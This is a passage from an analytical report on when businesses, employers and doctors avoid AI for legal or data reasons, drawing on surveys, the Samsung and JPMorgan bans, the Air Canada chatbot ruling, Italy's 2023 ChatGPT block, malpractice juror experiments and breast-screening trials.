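| Privacy or data protection | 22% | 52.7% | 8.0% |
| Unclear legal consequences | No figure | 53.6% | 7.5% |

The American and European figures differ mostly because different kinds of businesses answered. The North Carolina figures include businesses that have never thought about AI, such as a roofing firm that would probably tick "not applicable", while the European figures cover only businesses that had considered AI.

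If the two European columns describe the same answers, each figure for all businesses should be the same fraction of the figure for businesses that considered AI but didn't adopt it. The fraction varies slightly, from 12% for "not useful" to 14% for legal uncertainty and 15% for data protection, possibly because the columns come from different rounds of the survey. These fractions still suggest that only about one EU business in seven has considered AI and not adopted it.

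In the UK, 41% of businesses with ten or more employees told the ONS in June 2026 that nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months. Among the rest, lack of expertise was one of the most common obstacles, cited by around 18% of businesses with 100 to 249 employees. Between 7 and 14% cited cost, depending on business size. Businesses cited regulatory issues less often.

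Less common obstacles to adopting AI can still matter a lot to the businesses that face them. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that businesses most often cited having no need for AI or too little skill. But when businesses rated how much each obstacle they cited mattered, ethical concerns ranked highest, followed by high costs and unclear regulation.

### How much of this could be defensive

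Of the European businesses that had considered AI, 70.3% cited a lack of expertise and 53.6% cited legal uncertainty. At most 29.7% can have cited legal uncertainty without also citing a lack of expertise, which sets a rough upper limit on one kind of defensive non-use. At least 23.9%, nearly half of those with legal worries, must have cited both. Clearer law alone might not have changed these businesses' decisions, because they would still have lacked expertise.

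If one EU business in seven is in this group, those that cited legal uncertainty and did not also lack expertise make up at most about 4% of all EU businesses. Only some of them would be cases of defensive non-use, which also requires that AI would have done more good than harm. A business may be right to wait if nobody can tell it who is liable for the system's mistakes. "Unclear legal consequences" may also refer to the paperwork that the EU's AI legislation requires, in which case the concern is the cost of compliance more than blame.

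However, defensive non-use in general could exceed 4%. The figure leaves out businesses that cited data protection because they feared a fine, businesses that never considered AI because they assumed their lawyers would refuse, and restrictions within firms that already use AI. It could also be too high, because including legal consequences in a list of reasons may prompt people to tick that option. OTA worried that its own list would prompt doctors in the same way.

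American firms' forecasts are slight evidence that late legal vetoes are uncommon. According to TechInformed, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that just over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to use AI, and just over 21% were using it six months later, in the second quarter of 2026. If legal departments often stopped projects at the last moment, actual use should have fallen short of expectations. Such vetoes could still be common if enough other businesses adopted AI without having planned to.

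Employees can also choose not to use AI. Jones (2026), in *Why your employees aren't using AI*, reports Gallup data in which nearly half of the workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or worry about privacy and security. Many staff could therefore still avoid AI even if their employer removed every legal restriction.

### Company bans

Some employers have forbidden tools that their staff were already using. Bloomberg reported in May 2023 that Samsung Electronics had banned ChatGPT and similar services from company devices and internal networks after an engineer pasted sensitive source code into ChatGPT. Samsung told staff that data sent to such services is stored on outside servers, where it is hard to retrieve or delete, and that other users might see it. It described the ban as temporary. That November, Samsung announced its own generative AI model, Samsung Gauss, which its employees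 were already using.

The American bank JPMorgan Chase restricted employees' use of ChatGPT in February 2023. News reports at the time said the restriction was part of the bank's normal controls on outside software and that no particular incident had led to it. In August 2024, CNBC reported that the bank had given more than 60,000 employees an assistant called LLM Suite, which initially ran on a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The bank had not wanted to expose its data to outside providers.

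Samsung's ban is probably the best-known example of a company forbidding AI, but it isn't a good example of defensive non-use. The company was protecting its own trade secrets, and it would have had the same reason even if nobody could have blamed or sued it. JPMorgan's case is harder to classify because a leak of customers' data would harm the customers as well as bring fines and lawsuits.

Samsung and JPMorgan both relaxed their restrictions once they could offer staff an AI assistant they controlled. This suggests they were worried mainly about where their data went, and less about the quality of the answers. Samsung's employees went without an approved general-purpose assistant for about six months, and JPMorgan's for about eighteen. Neither company appears to have published an estimate of what it lost as a result.

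### The Air Canada ruling

Companies that worry about a chatbot's answers can point to a real case. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the answer linked to, did not allow claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay.

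Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, but the tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

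The sum was trivial for an airline, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The bad publicity was probably worse, since newspapers around the world covered the case. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, so there was little doubt about what the answer was or who had published it.

If the chatbot had given Moffatt only a telephone number, Moffatt might have bought a full-price ticket without learning that a reduced fare existed. As with the hospital group's blocked answers, there would have been no wrong answer to complain about.

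Still, the ruling is a weak argument for withdrawing chatbots. The correct policy was already on Air Canada's website, so making the chatbot's answer match it should have been easy. Liability gave the airline a reason to do that. The conversation also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably much simpler than current AI.

### How a ban can move the risk

A ban on AI can increase the risk it was meant to remove, because staff may turn to shadow AI, which means AI tools used for work without the employer's approval. An employee who can't use AI on a company laptop can paste a work document into a free account on their own phone, where the company has no record of it and no contract with the supplier.

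In this invented example, 1,000 employees want to use AI. If the company provides an approved tool, each of them has a 0.2% chance of causing a serious data leak in a given year, which makes 2 leaks a year. A personal account is riskier, with a 1% chance. If the company bans AI and 30% of the employees carry on with personal accounts, it should expect 3 leaks. In general, the ban causes fewer leaks than the approved tool only if

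*s* × *c* < *a*,

where *s* is the share of employees who ignore the ban, *c* is the risk from a personal account and *a* is the risk from the approved tool. With these numbers, the ban is safer only if fewer than 20% of employees ignore it.

If the company did nothing, all 1,000 employees might use personal accounts, and it should expect 10 leaks. So the ban is much better than doing nothing but worse than providing a tool. This may be why companies such as Samsung banned AI first and offered an alternative later.

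A ban on AI may appeal to a manager who mainly wants to avoid blame. If an employee leaks data through a forbidden tool, the manager can point to the rule, though customers and regulators might still hold the company responsible.

### How common shadow AI is

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about shadow AI on 7 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports the agency's view that staff who give company or customer data to unapproved tools probably increase the risk of data breaches, lost intellectual property and failure to meet regulations. An attacker who exploits a flaw in an AI agent, which acts on a user's behalf, could also gain the agent's data and privileges. According to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, consumer AI services may well store what employees enter or use it to improve the service,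 unless specific privacy controls are in place.

David Chismon, one of the agency's technical directors, said that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". The agency advised them to reduce shadow AI without expecting to eliminate it, talk openly with staff about the tools they want, and set clear rules for using AI securely.

To show that the problem is widespread, the NCSC cited Microsoft research which found that 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, so it benefits if they believe their staff will otherwise use another company's. The 71% also includes people who used an unapproved tool only once, just as figures for defensive medicine include doctors who ordered only one defensive test.

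UK government statistics are less dramatic, but they don't measure shadow AI directly. In data from the Office for National Statistics, 55% of employed people used AI for work or education in mid-2026, while 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used it. Much of the gap could exist without any shadow AI. Large firms employ more people and are more likely to use AI, so the 35% of businesses that use it could easily employ more than half of the workforce. The 55% figure also includes self-employed people and people who used AI only for education.

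In the US survey, also publicly funded, 23% of firms said that their workers used AI for work tasks, compared with 18% that used it in a business function. Bonney and colleagues conclude that workers sometimes use AI without the firm formally adopting it. But firms answered both questions, so the survey covers only the use that the respondent knew about and misses any that workers hide from their employers.

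"Unapproved" also covers tools that nobody has forbidden. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* reports that 17% of businesses that use AI have no policy on it, and only 56% of large businesses have a formal written one. An employee at a firm without a policy may have no way to get approval.

### Whether bans cause shadow AI

The NCSC thinks restrictive policies contribute to unauthorised AI use. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reports that staff often turn to unauthorised tools because the approved ones don't meet their needs, or because policies are unclear or too restrictive. The agency had made a similar argument about unapproved software in general in *Spotlight on shadow IT*, where its researcher Simon B (2023) advised organisations to find out what staff need and to let them say openly when a policy stops them from working effectively.

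This is plausible advice from people who see many organisations, but it doesn't compare firms with and without bans. Even a survey that found more shadow AI at firms with bans would prove little about the effect of bans. Samsung introduced its ban because an employee had already leaked code, so risky use can lead to a ban as well as result from one. A ban also makes existing use count as shadow AI, even if nobody changes what they do.

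Some shadow AI use would continue under any policy. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* points out that people may hide their AI use because they see it as cheating or don't want to seem lazy or less capable. Lifting a ban would do little to stop employees from hiding it from colleagues for these reasons.

To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to follow staff at firms that introduce a ban and at similar firms that don't. No study appears to have done this. The closest evidence comes from Italy, where almost everyone lost access to ChatGPT on the same day.

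### Italy without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that ChatGPT broke privacy law, shortly after a security flaw had let some users see other people's chats. OpenAI cut off access from Italy in response, then restored it on 28 April after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data to train its models. The block was a natural experiment because it came without warning, had nothing to do with how productive Italians were, and did not affect neighbouring countries.

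Many Italians looked for a way around the ChatGPT ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with other EU countries. One measure was Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On a scale where 100 is a country's peak during the period, searches in Italy rose about 52 points above the level predicted from the other countries on the first working day, and an average of 21 points above it over the week. Use of Tor bridges, a form of encrypted routing that is hard to block, rose by about 9%, but there was no clear increase in use of the ordinary Tor network.

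The VPN searches are good evidence that a block leads people to look for workarounds, though they don't prove that anyone used one. They are weaker evidence about employers' bans, because many companies forbid VPNs on their own networks and staff who ignore an employer's rule risk their jobs, whereas Italy's order was aimed at OpenAI, not its users.

Researchers also measured changes in programmers' work. They used GitHub, where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every public change. All three analyses used difference-in-differences, as many of the malpractice studies did, with programmers in nearby countries as the comparison group.

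| Study | Comparison countries | Time under the block | Overall output | Less experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 draft | Austria, France | First 2 working days | About 50% fewer software releases by users with an employer or other affiliation | No consistent pattern |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Austria, France, Spain | First 4 working days | No clear change | Up about 8% |
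| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | France, Portugal | 4 weeks | Down 6.4% | Down 15.2% |

The 50% figure refers to releases, meaning finished versions that other people can install. On a typical day, only 2.4% of these users published one, and the block cut this share by about 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their output showed no significant change, and releases recovered within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced this draft with a different analysis.

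The new version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), followed more than 36,000 users. Experienced programmers, and programmers overall, were about as likely as before to produce something on a given day, but they resolved fewer reported problems. Those with newer accounts became slightly more productive, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The paper suggests that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, or that it had been distracting them.

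In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They analysed 88,022 users over sixteen weeks: eight before the block, four during it and four after. Output, measured as the total of new projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes to shared projects, fell by 6.4% during the block (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10%). It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and did not change significantly among more experienced users. Users also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though this was only marginally significant.

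Bonabi and colleagues argue that the earlier study was too short to capture effects on work that takes weeks. That can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a fall of nearly 8% in the first week alone. Kreitmeir and Raschky also recorded whether a user did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user did. A beginner who worked on more days but made fewer changes on each could therefore show an increase in one study and a fall in the other. The studies also defined beginners differently, one as the newer half of accounts and the other as the newest quarter.

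The estimated 6.4% fall may be somewhat too high. Italian output was already drifting down relative to France and Portugal before the block, although none of the weekly differences was statistically significant. The weekly estimates imply a fall of about 4% when the baseline is only the last four weeks before the block. VPN use biases the estimate downward, because people who still reached ChatGPT that way are counted as having lost it.

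It is also unclear how much access to AI the programmers lost. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues say both launched in Europe after the block. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, kept working. If programmers had switched to it, output should have fallen less in the languages it supported. Output fell by 5.2% in those languages and 8.5% in others, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

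### From output to wider costs

Counting changes to code is a crude way to measure productivity, since a programmer can make many small changes without producing anything useful. The studies also cover only public projects, so they miss most of the code that companies write for themselves.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. While ChatGPT was blocked in Italy, the Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. The effect was larger among analysts whose earlier reports appeared to be written with AI, which makes it more likely that losing ChatGPT was the cause.

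*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), found that Italian companies whose work was more exposed to AI lost about 9% of their stock market value relative to less exposed ones during the block. Smaller and newer companies lost more. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

A company's value depends on many years of profits, so a month without a chatbot can't plausibly reduce it by 9%. Investors may have expected more restrictions to follow, which would also explain why the affected shares did not recover noticeably in the two months after the service came back. If so, the 9% mostly reflects fear of future regulation and is not a sound estimate of the cost of an employer's ban.

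### How far results from 2023 still apply

ChatGPT was four months old when Italy lost access to it, and few people had reorganised their work around it. It also made many mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. A beginner could well have been better off without it. Programmers now give whole tasks to far more capable AI agents, so losing access to all AI would probably reduce their output by much more than 6%.

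Losing access to a single AI product might be less disruptive than it was in 2023, because there are now many alternatives. These alternatives also make an employer's ban harder to enforce, since staff who lose one tool can open another on their phones within minutes.

The Italian block was also short, and people widely expected it to end, so programmers could put off some work until ChatGPT came back. Bonabi and colleagues found that reviews, discussions and reports of problems rose to 9.6% above their earlier level after the block. They interpret this as programmers using the time ChatGPT saved them to help others, but some of the increase may have been a backlog. Staff at JPMorgan, who waited about a year and a half for an approved assistant, could not have postponed their work in the same way.

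## Doctors and hospitals deciding whether to use AI

Most American doctors now use AI, mainly for paperwork and looking up research. In experiments on malpractice cases, mock jurors tend to blame a doctor less for following an AI tool's advice than for rejecting it. Fear of liability could therefore push doctors towards AI as well as away from it. A doctor who never consults AI for diagnosis is also fairly safe from liability at present, because courts compare doctors with their colleagues, most of whom don't use it for diagnosis either.

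### Who is liable

*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions, some outside healthcare, about physical injuries from AI or other software. Courts seemed to treat AI like any other software, so a ruling about a drug-ordering screen could later affect a case about a diagnostic model.

Following the software does not protect a doctor if the software was wrong. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a 2023 case from Alabama, a heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the doctors should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the negligence claim against the developer, partly because the software licence left the final decision to doctors.

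Similarly, a patient who sues a doctor for overriding the software has to show that the override was unreasonable. Mello and Guha point out that AI works better for some groups of patients than for others, which makes it hard to prove that a doctor should have known when to distrust it.

Patients can also sue the hospital, for example over a failure to update its software. A hospital can reduce this risk through its contract with the developer, who might agree to pay for errors in the model's output while the hospital pays for misuse. Developers usually try to disclaim liability, but Mello and Guha think hospitals can bargain because so many developers are competing for their business and data.

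Mello and Guha advise hospitals to judge each tool by how likely it is to make errors, how likely someone is to catch them, how much harm they could do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. The last factor is sensible for a hospital's lawyers to consider, but it could distort the decision. If two tools cause equal harm, the hospital will be warier of the one whose errors are easier to prove. None of the four factors covers patients who are harmed because the hospital did not buy the tool, although Mello and Guha acknowledge elsewhere that such harm is possible.

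The law has changed little since their review. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reported in November that experts still saw few precedents on AI and malpractice. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the ordinary test for medical negligence still applies, and NHS hospital trusts can't hand their duty of care to someone else.

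### When not using AI could become negligence

The lawyer Annmarie Giblin gives the example of a clinic that reads a mammogram without AI and misses a cancer that an available tool would have caught. She told Bloomberg Tax (*Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation*, 2025) that deciding not to use the tool could itself be malpractice, though she didn't think the law treated it that way yet. Natale likewise argues that Italian law should recognise that a doctor who unjustifiably refuses to use adequate AI may be negligent by omission.

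A tool can become part of the standard of care in several ways, probably most often because most doctors start using it. A professional body may also recommend it, and a doctor who ignores the guideline then has to explain why. The economist Anton Korinek told Bloomberg Tax that AI was not yet part of the standard of care, because that would take common evidence of superiority, validated standards and professional guidelines.

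Occasionally a court decides that a whole profession's standard practice is inadequate. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held ophthalmologists liable for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people that young. The court reasoned that the test was cheap, simple and harmless. This reasoning is harder to apply to AI that reads scans, because its false alarms lead to further tests and sometimes to biopsies.

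English law leaves room for a similar decision. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. The later case of *Bolitho* added that this opinion must be logically defensible, so a patient could argue that rejecting a proven tool is negligent even if other doctors also reject it. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, however, Berz (2026) argues that better average accuracy is not enough to create a duty to use a tool. A tool that is more accurate than doctors overall may be less accurate for a minority group, and a doctor who can't see how it reached an answer can't tell which patients are affected. Berz would require doctors to use a tool only when their institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge when to rely on it.

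This seems right for an individual doctor, but it could make it too easy for hospitals to avoid responsibility. If the duty begins only when the hospital endorses a tool, a hospital that never evaluates tools protects its doctors from it. A patient would then have to argue that the hospital was negligent in not evaluating them.

Proving that AI would have made a difference may be easier in radiology than elsewhere because hospitals keep their scans. A patient's lawyer could run an AI tool on an old image and show the jury what it flags. The defence could reply that the lawyer chose the one tool that found the cancer, or a newer version than the hospital could have bought. Even so, harm from not using AI would be easier to attribute in radiology than on a night-time advice line.

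Lawsuits have tended to follow the introduction of new imaging technology more quickly over time. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites data from Cook County, Illinois, where the first suit came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. Those suits concerned the use of the technology, so they are only a loose guide to when someone will win a case over failing to use AI.

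### How mock jurors judge a doctor who rejects AI advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less liability.

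*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The study included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
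| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose | Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

In 2020, a doctor's score depended more on whether the AI had recommended the treatment than on whether the treatment was standard. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was the same for the nonstandard dose, which was five times the usual one. Giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one raised the score by only 0.68 points. A doctor who wanted to avoid blame should therefore have followed the AI, even when it recommended the nonstandard dose.

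Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, and the four ratings do fall in the same order. But the AI's agreement raised ratings by only 0.42 points in 2023, about a third as much as in the earlier study. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting or rejecting its advice no longer made a significant difference. The later study worded its question differently, so it isn't clear whether people had become less impressed by AI.

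Both papers conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. The experiments can't establish this, because the hospital already used the AI routinely in every version. In the 2020 results, a doctor who consults the AI and gives the standard dose is rated 5.77 if the AI agrees and 4.55 if it doesn't. Whether a doctor who already intends to give that dose should risk the lower rating by consulting the AI depends on how jurors would rate the same treatment without any AI, which neither study measured. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show whether a hospital should introduce AI.

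### Missed findings in radiology

A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues did include a case without AI. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (682), and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. In some versions an AI tool had missed the problem too, and in others it had flagged it. Some participants also learned how often the tool was wrong: either that 1% of its negative results were mistaken, or that 50% of its positive ones were. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

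| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists fared worst with jurors when they contradicted a correct AI flag. This gives them a reason to order a follow-up scan whenever the AI flags something, even if they are confident that nothing is there. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he was concerned about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. Telling jurors the AI's error rate helped the radiologist, though much more clearly in the brain bleed case than in the cancer case. Hospitals therefore also have a legal reason to measure how often their AI tools are wrong.

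The results are a weaker reason to avoid AI altogether. A radiologist who changes their mind after a correct flag doesn't miss the bleed, so there is no lawsuit. Suppose the AI would flag 80% of the bleeds that a radiologist would otherwise miss, and the radiologist accepts a share *k* of those correct flags. For each bleed the radiologist would have missed alone, the chance of losing a case is

0.8 × (1 − *k*) × 0.729 + 0.2 × 0.5

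with AI and 0.563 without it. Using AI is legally safer if *k* is above about 21%. A radiologist would have to dismiss almost four in five correct flags before the tool became a liability. The calculation assumes that every missed bleed leads to a trial, and it leaves out any bleed that the radiologist would have found alone but misses because the AI did not flag it.

The no-AI version is also only a rough stand-in for a doctor who declines to use AI, because participants weren't told that the hospital had an AI tool and the radiologist had left it off. Jurors might judge the radiologist much more harshly if they knew this.

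In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about the same missed brain bleed. When the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 did (52.9%). This difference gives radiologists a reason to form their own opinion first, which takes longer. Doing so may also make them more accurate, but the experiment tested only how jurors view the procedure, and the patient suffered the same injury in both versions.

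These studies leave out most of what happens in a trial, including competing experts and jury deliberation. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* also notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court. The studies still give a rough idea of what a doctor or an insurer might expect from a jury, and that expectation influences settlements too.

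### A model of the doctor's choice

In *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, Dai and Singh analyse mathematically when a doctor would consult AI. The doctor chooses between a standard and a nonstandard treatment, one of which is right for the patient. They know the probability *α* that the standard treatment is right, and can consult an AI tool that is right with probability *ρ*. The doctor cares about the patient, income and lawsuits. They may earn a fee for using the AI and extra revenue from the nonstandard treatment.

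In the model's version of current law, a doctor who gives the standard treatment is not liable, whatever the AI advised. A doctor who gives the nonstandard treatment can be liable if it harms the patient, and the expected liability is higher if the AI advised against the treatment and lower if the AI recommended it.

Doctors may use AI where it adds little and avoid it where it would help. A doctor who is almost certain about the treatment may run the tool to collect the fee, since it is unlikely to contradict the doctor's choice, and then ignore its advice. A doctor who is less certain may prefer not to use it.

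A simplified case without fees shows how avoidance can arise. Let the difference in value between a good and a bad outcome be 1, and let *c* be the patient's cost from the use of AI, such as a loss of privacy. If the doctor leans towards the standard treatment, consulting the AI and following its advice helps the patient when *ρ* − *c* > *α*. But with probability *α*(1 − *ρ*), the AI will wrongly recommend the nonstandard treatment and expose the doctor to a lawsuit. If the doctor gives this liability a weight of *L*, they will consult the AI only if

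*ρ* − *c* − *α*(1 − *ρ*)*L* > *α*.

With *ρ* = 0.9, *c* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, consulting the AI benefits the patient whenever the doctor is less than 85% sure of the standard treatment, but the doctor consults it only when less than about 77% sure. Between those two levels, the patient gets the standard treatment without the check, which is defensive non-use on a small scale. Extra revenue from the nonstandard treatment can offset this effect, but if the extra revenue is large, the doctor may prescribe that treatment without consulting the AI, which is a different kind of underuse.

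Dai and Singh also find that doctors can be less willing to use an AI tool for some patients when it is more accurate. A doctor who is set on the nonstandard treatment knows that if that treatment turns out to be wrong, an accurate AI will probably have recommended the standard one, and a lawyer could use that against them. In the cases behind this result, the doctor was going to ignore the AI anyway, so the patient loses little when the doctor stops using it.

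The model may overestimate how much legal protection standard care gives doctors. In the experiment by Tobia and colleagues, participants rated doctors who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice well below those who gave it with the AI's support. If real juries judge the same way, consulting the AI carries a risk that the model does not include, and doctors have more reason to avoid using AI.

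Dai and Singh compare current law with a rule that makes the AI's recommendation the standard of care, so that doctors are liable for departing from it in either direction. The second rule reduces underuse for some patients and increases it for others. Both rules attach liability to what doctors do with the AI's advice. A duty to consult the AI would affect the decision to use it more directly, because leaving it switched off would no longer be legally safe.

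### What doctors use AI for

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, surveyed 1,692 doctors in January and February 2026. The summary of the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) states that over 80% use AI professionally, but the detailed results show that 72% do. The survey's total of 81% is for "awareness or use" and includes another 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. Use has still risen quickly, from 38% in 2023.

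Doctors also want the law to be clearer. When doctors ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase trust and adoption, 31% put clear liability frameworks first, and this option had the best average rank. They also considered coverage under standard malpractice insurance one of the most important features of an AI tool.

Worry about liability evidently doesn't keep most doctors from using AI for something. It could still affect what they use it for:

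| Use | Share of doctors, 2024 | Share of doctors, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts and visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

This pattern fits a fear of lawsuits, since a diagnosis is easier to sue over than a billing code, but it also fits a dislike of paperwork. Diagnostic tools suit fewer specialties; a psychiatrist, for example, has little use for software that reads scans. But relevance can't be the whole explanation, because among doctors who considered each use relevant to their practice, 70% already used AI for research summaries or expected to within the year, compared with 45% for diagnosis. The survey didn't ask doctors who neither used AI nor expected to whether liability was the reason.

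Doctors may also be cautious about where a tool comes from. About 71% were concerned about patients' privacy when using AI that their institution had not provided, compared with 42% for AI that it had. An institution's approval might reassure them about blame as well as privacy. Natale expects some doctors to rely only on certified AI and to write long justifications for following or rejecting its advice. The AMA survey has no figures on either practice, or on how hospitals configure their tools.

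The AMA has a stake in the subject. Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that in November 2026 it called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI harms patients. The ranking shows that doctors would welcome clearer rules, but not that they would accept clear rules that made them more liable.

### The cost of not using AI in breast screening

Breast screening has some of the best trial evidence on what patients lose without AI. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones with the AI's marks to help them.

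Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025) that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. The rate of false alarms was about the same, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* (2026) that, over two years, interval cancers, which are found between screenings, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results established that AI screening was not meaningfully worse.

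For a programme that screens 100,000 women without AI, these rates imply the following:

- Screening finds about 140 fewer cancers.
- About 20 more women develop interval cancers, though the true figure could be anywhere from 60 more to 30 fewer.
- Radiologists do about 92,000 extra readings.

The trial has not shown whether AI reduces deaths, and finding 140 more cancers does not mean saving 140 lives. If all of those cancers would have caused symptoms before the next screening, the AI group should have had about 140 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, but it had only 20 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed anyone. The best-established benefit is the time AI saves radiologists, and its value depends on what they do with it.

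The estimate also applies only to programmes where two readers check each scan, which is common in Europe. American clinics usually use one reader per scan, so AI might find more additional cancers there, but it would save less work if a radiologist still had to read every scan.

Defensive behaviour causes only part of this harm, and nobody knows how large that part is. A clinic may instead be waiting for a budget, a software integration or the next trial. *Radiologist burnout* does cite a survey in which over 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. If that fear caused a tenth of the non-use in a system that screened a million women without AI, it would be responsible for about 140 cancers found late or not at all, and perhaps 20 interval cancers.

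### Requiring a human to check the AI

A hospital that adopts AI can require a doctor to approve every AI recommendation. The law encourages this. According to Shryock (2026), in *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?*, US state laws and medical boards increasingly hold clinicians ultimately accountable for accepting or rejecting AI recommendations. Developers also have a reason to want a doctor's approval, since leaving the final decision to doctors helped the developer in the *Sampson* case.

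Human review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose the AI is right with probability *ρ*, and the reviewer corrects a share *f* of its wrong answers but also overturns a share *w* of its right ones. Review helps if

(1 − *ρ*)*f* > *ρw*.

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer catches 30% of its errors, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer overturns less than 3.3% of the AI's correct answers. If the AI is right 98% of the time, that limit falls to 0.6%. A reviewer who made last year's model more accurate could therefore make this year's less accurate by reviewing in the same way.

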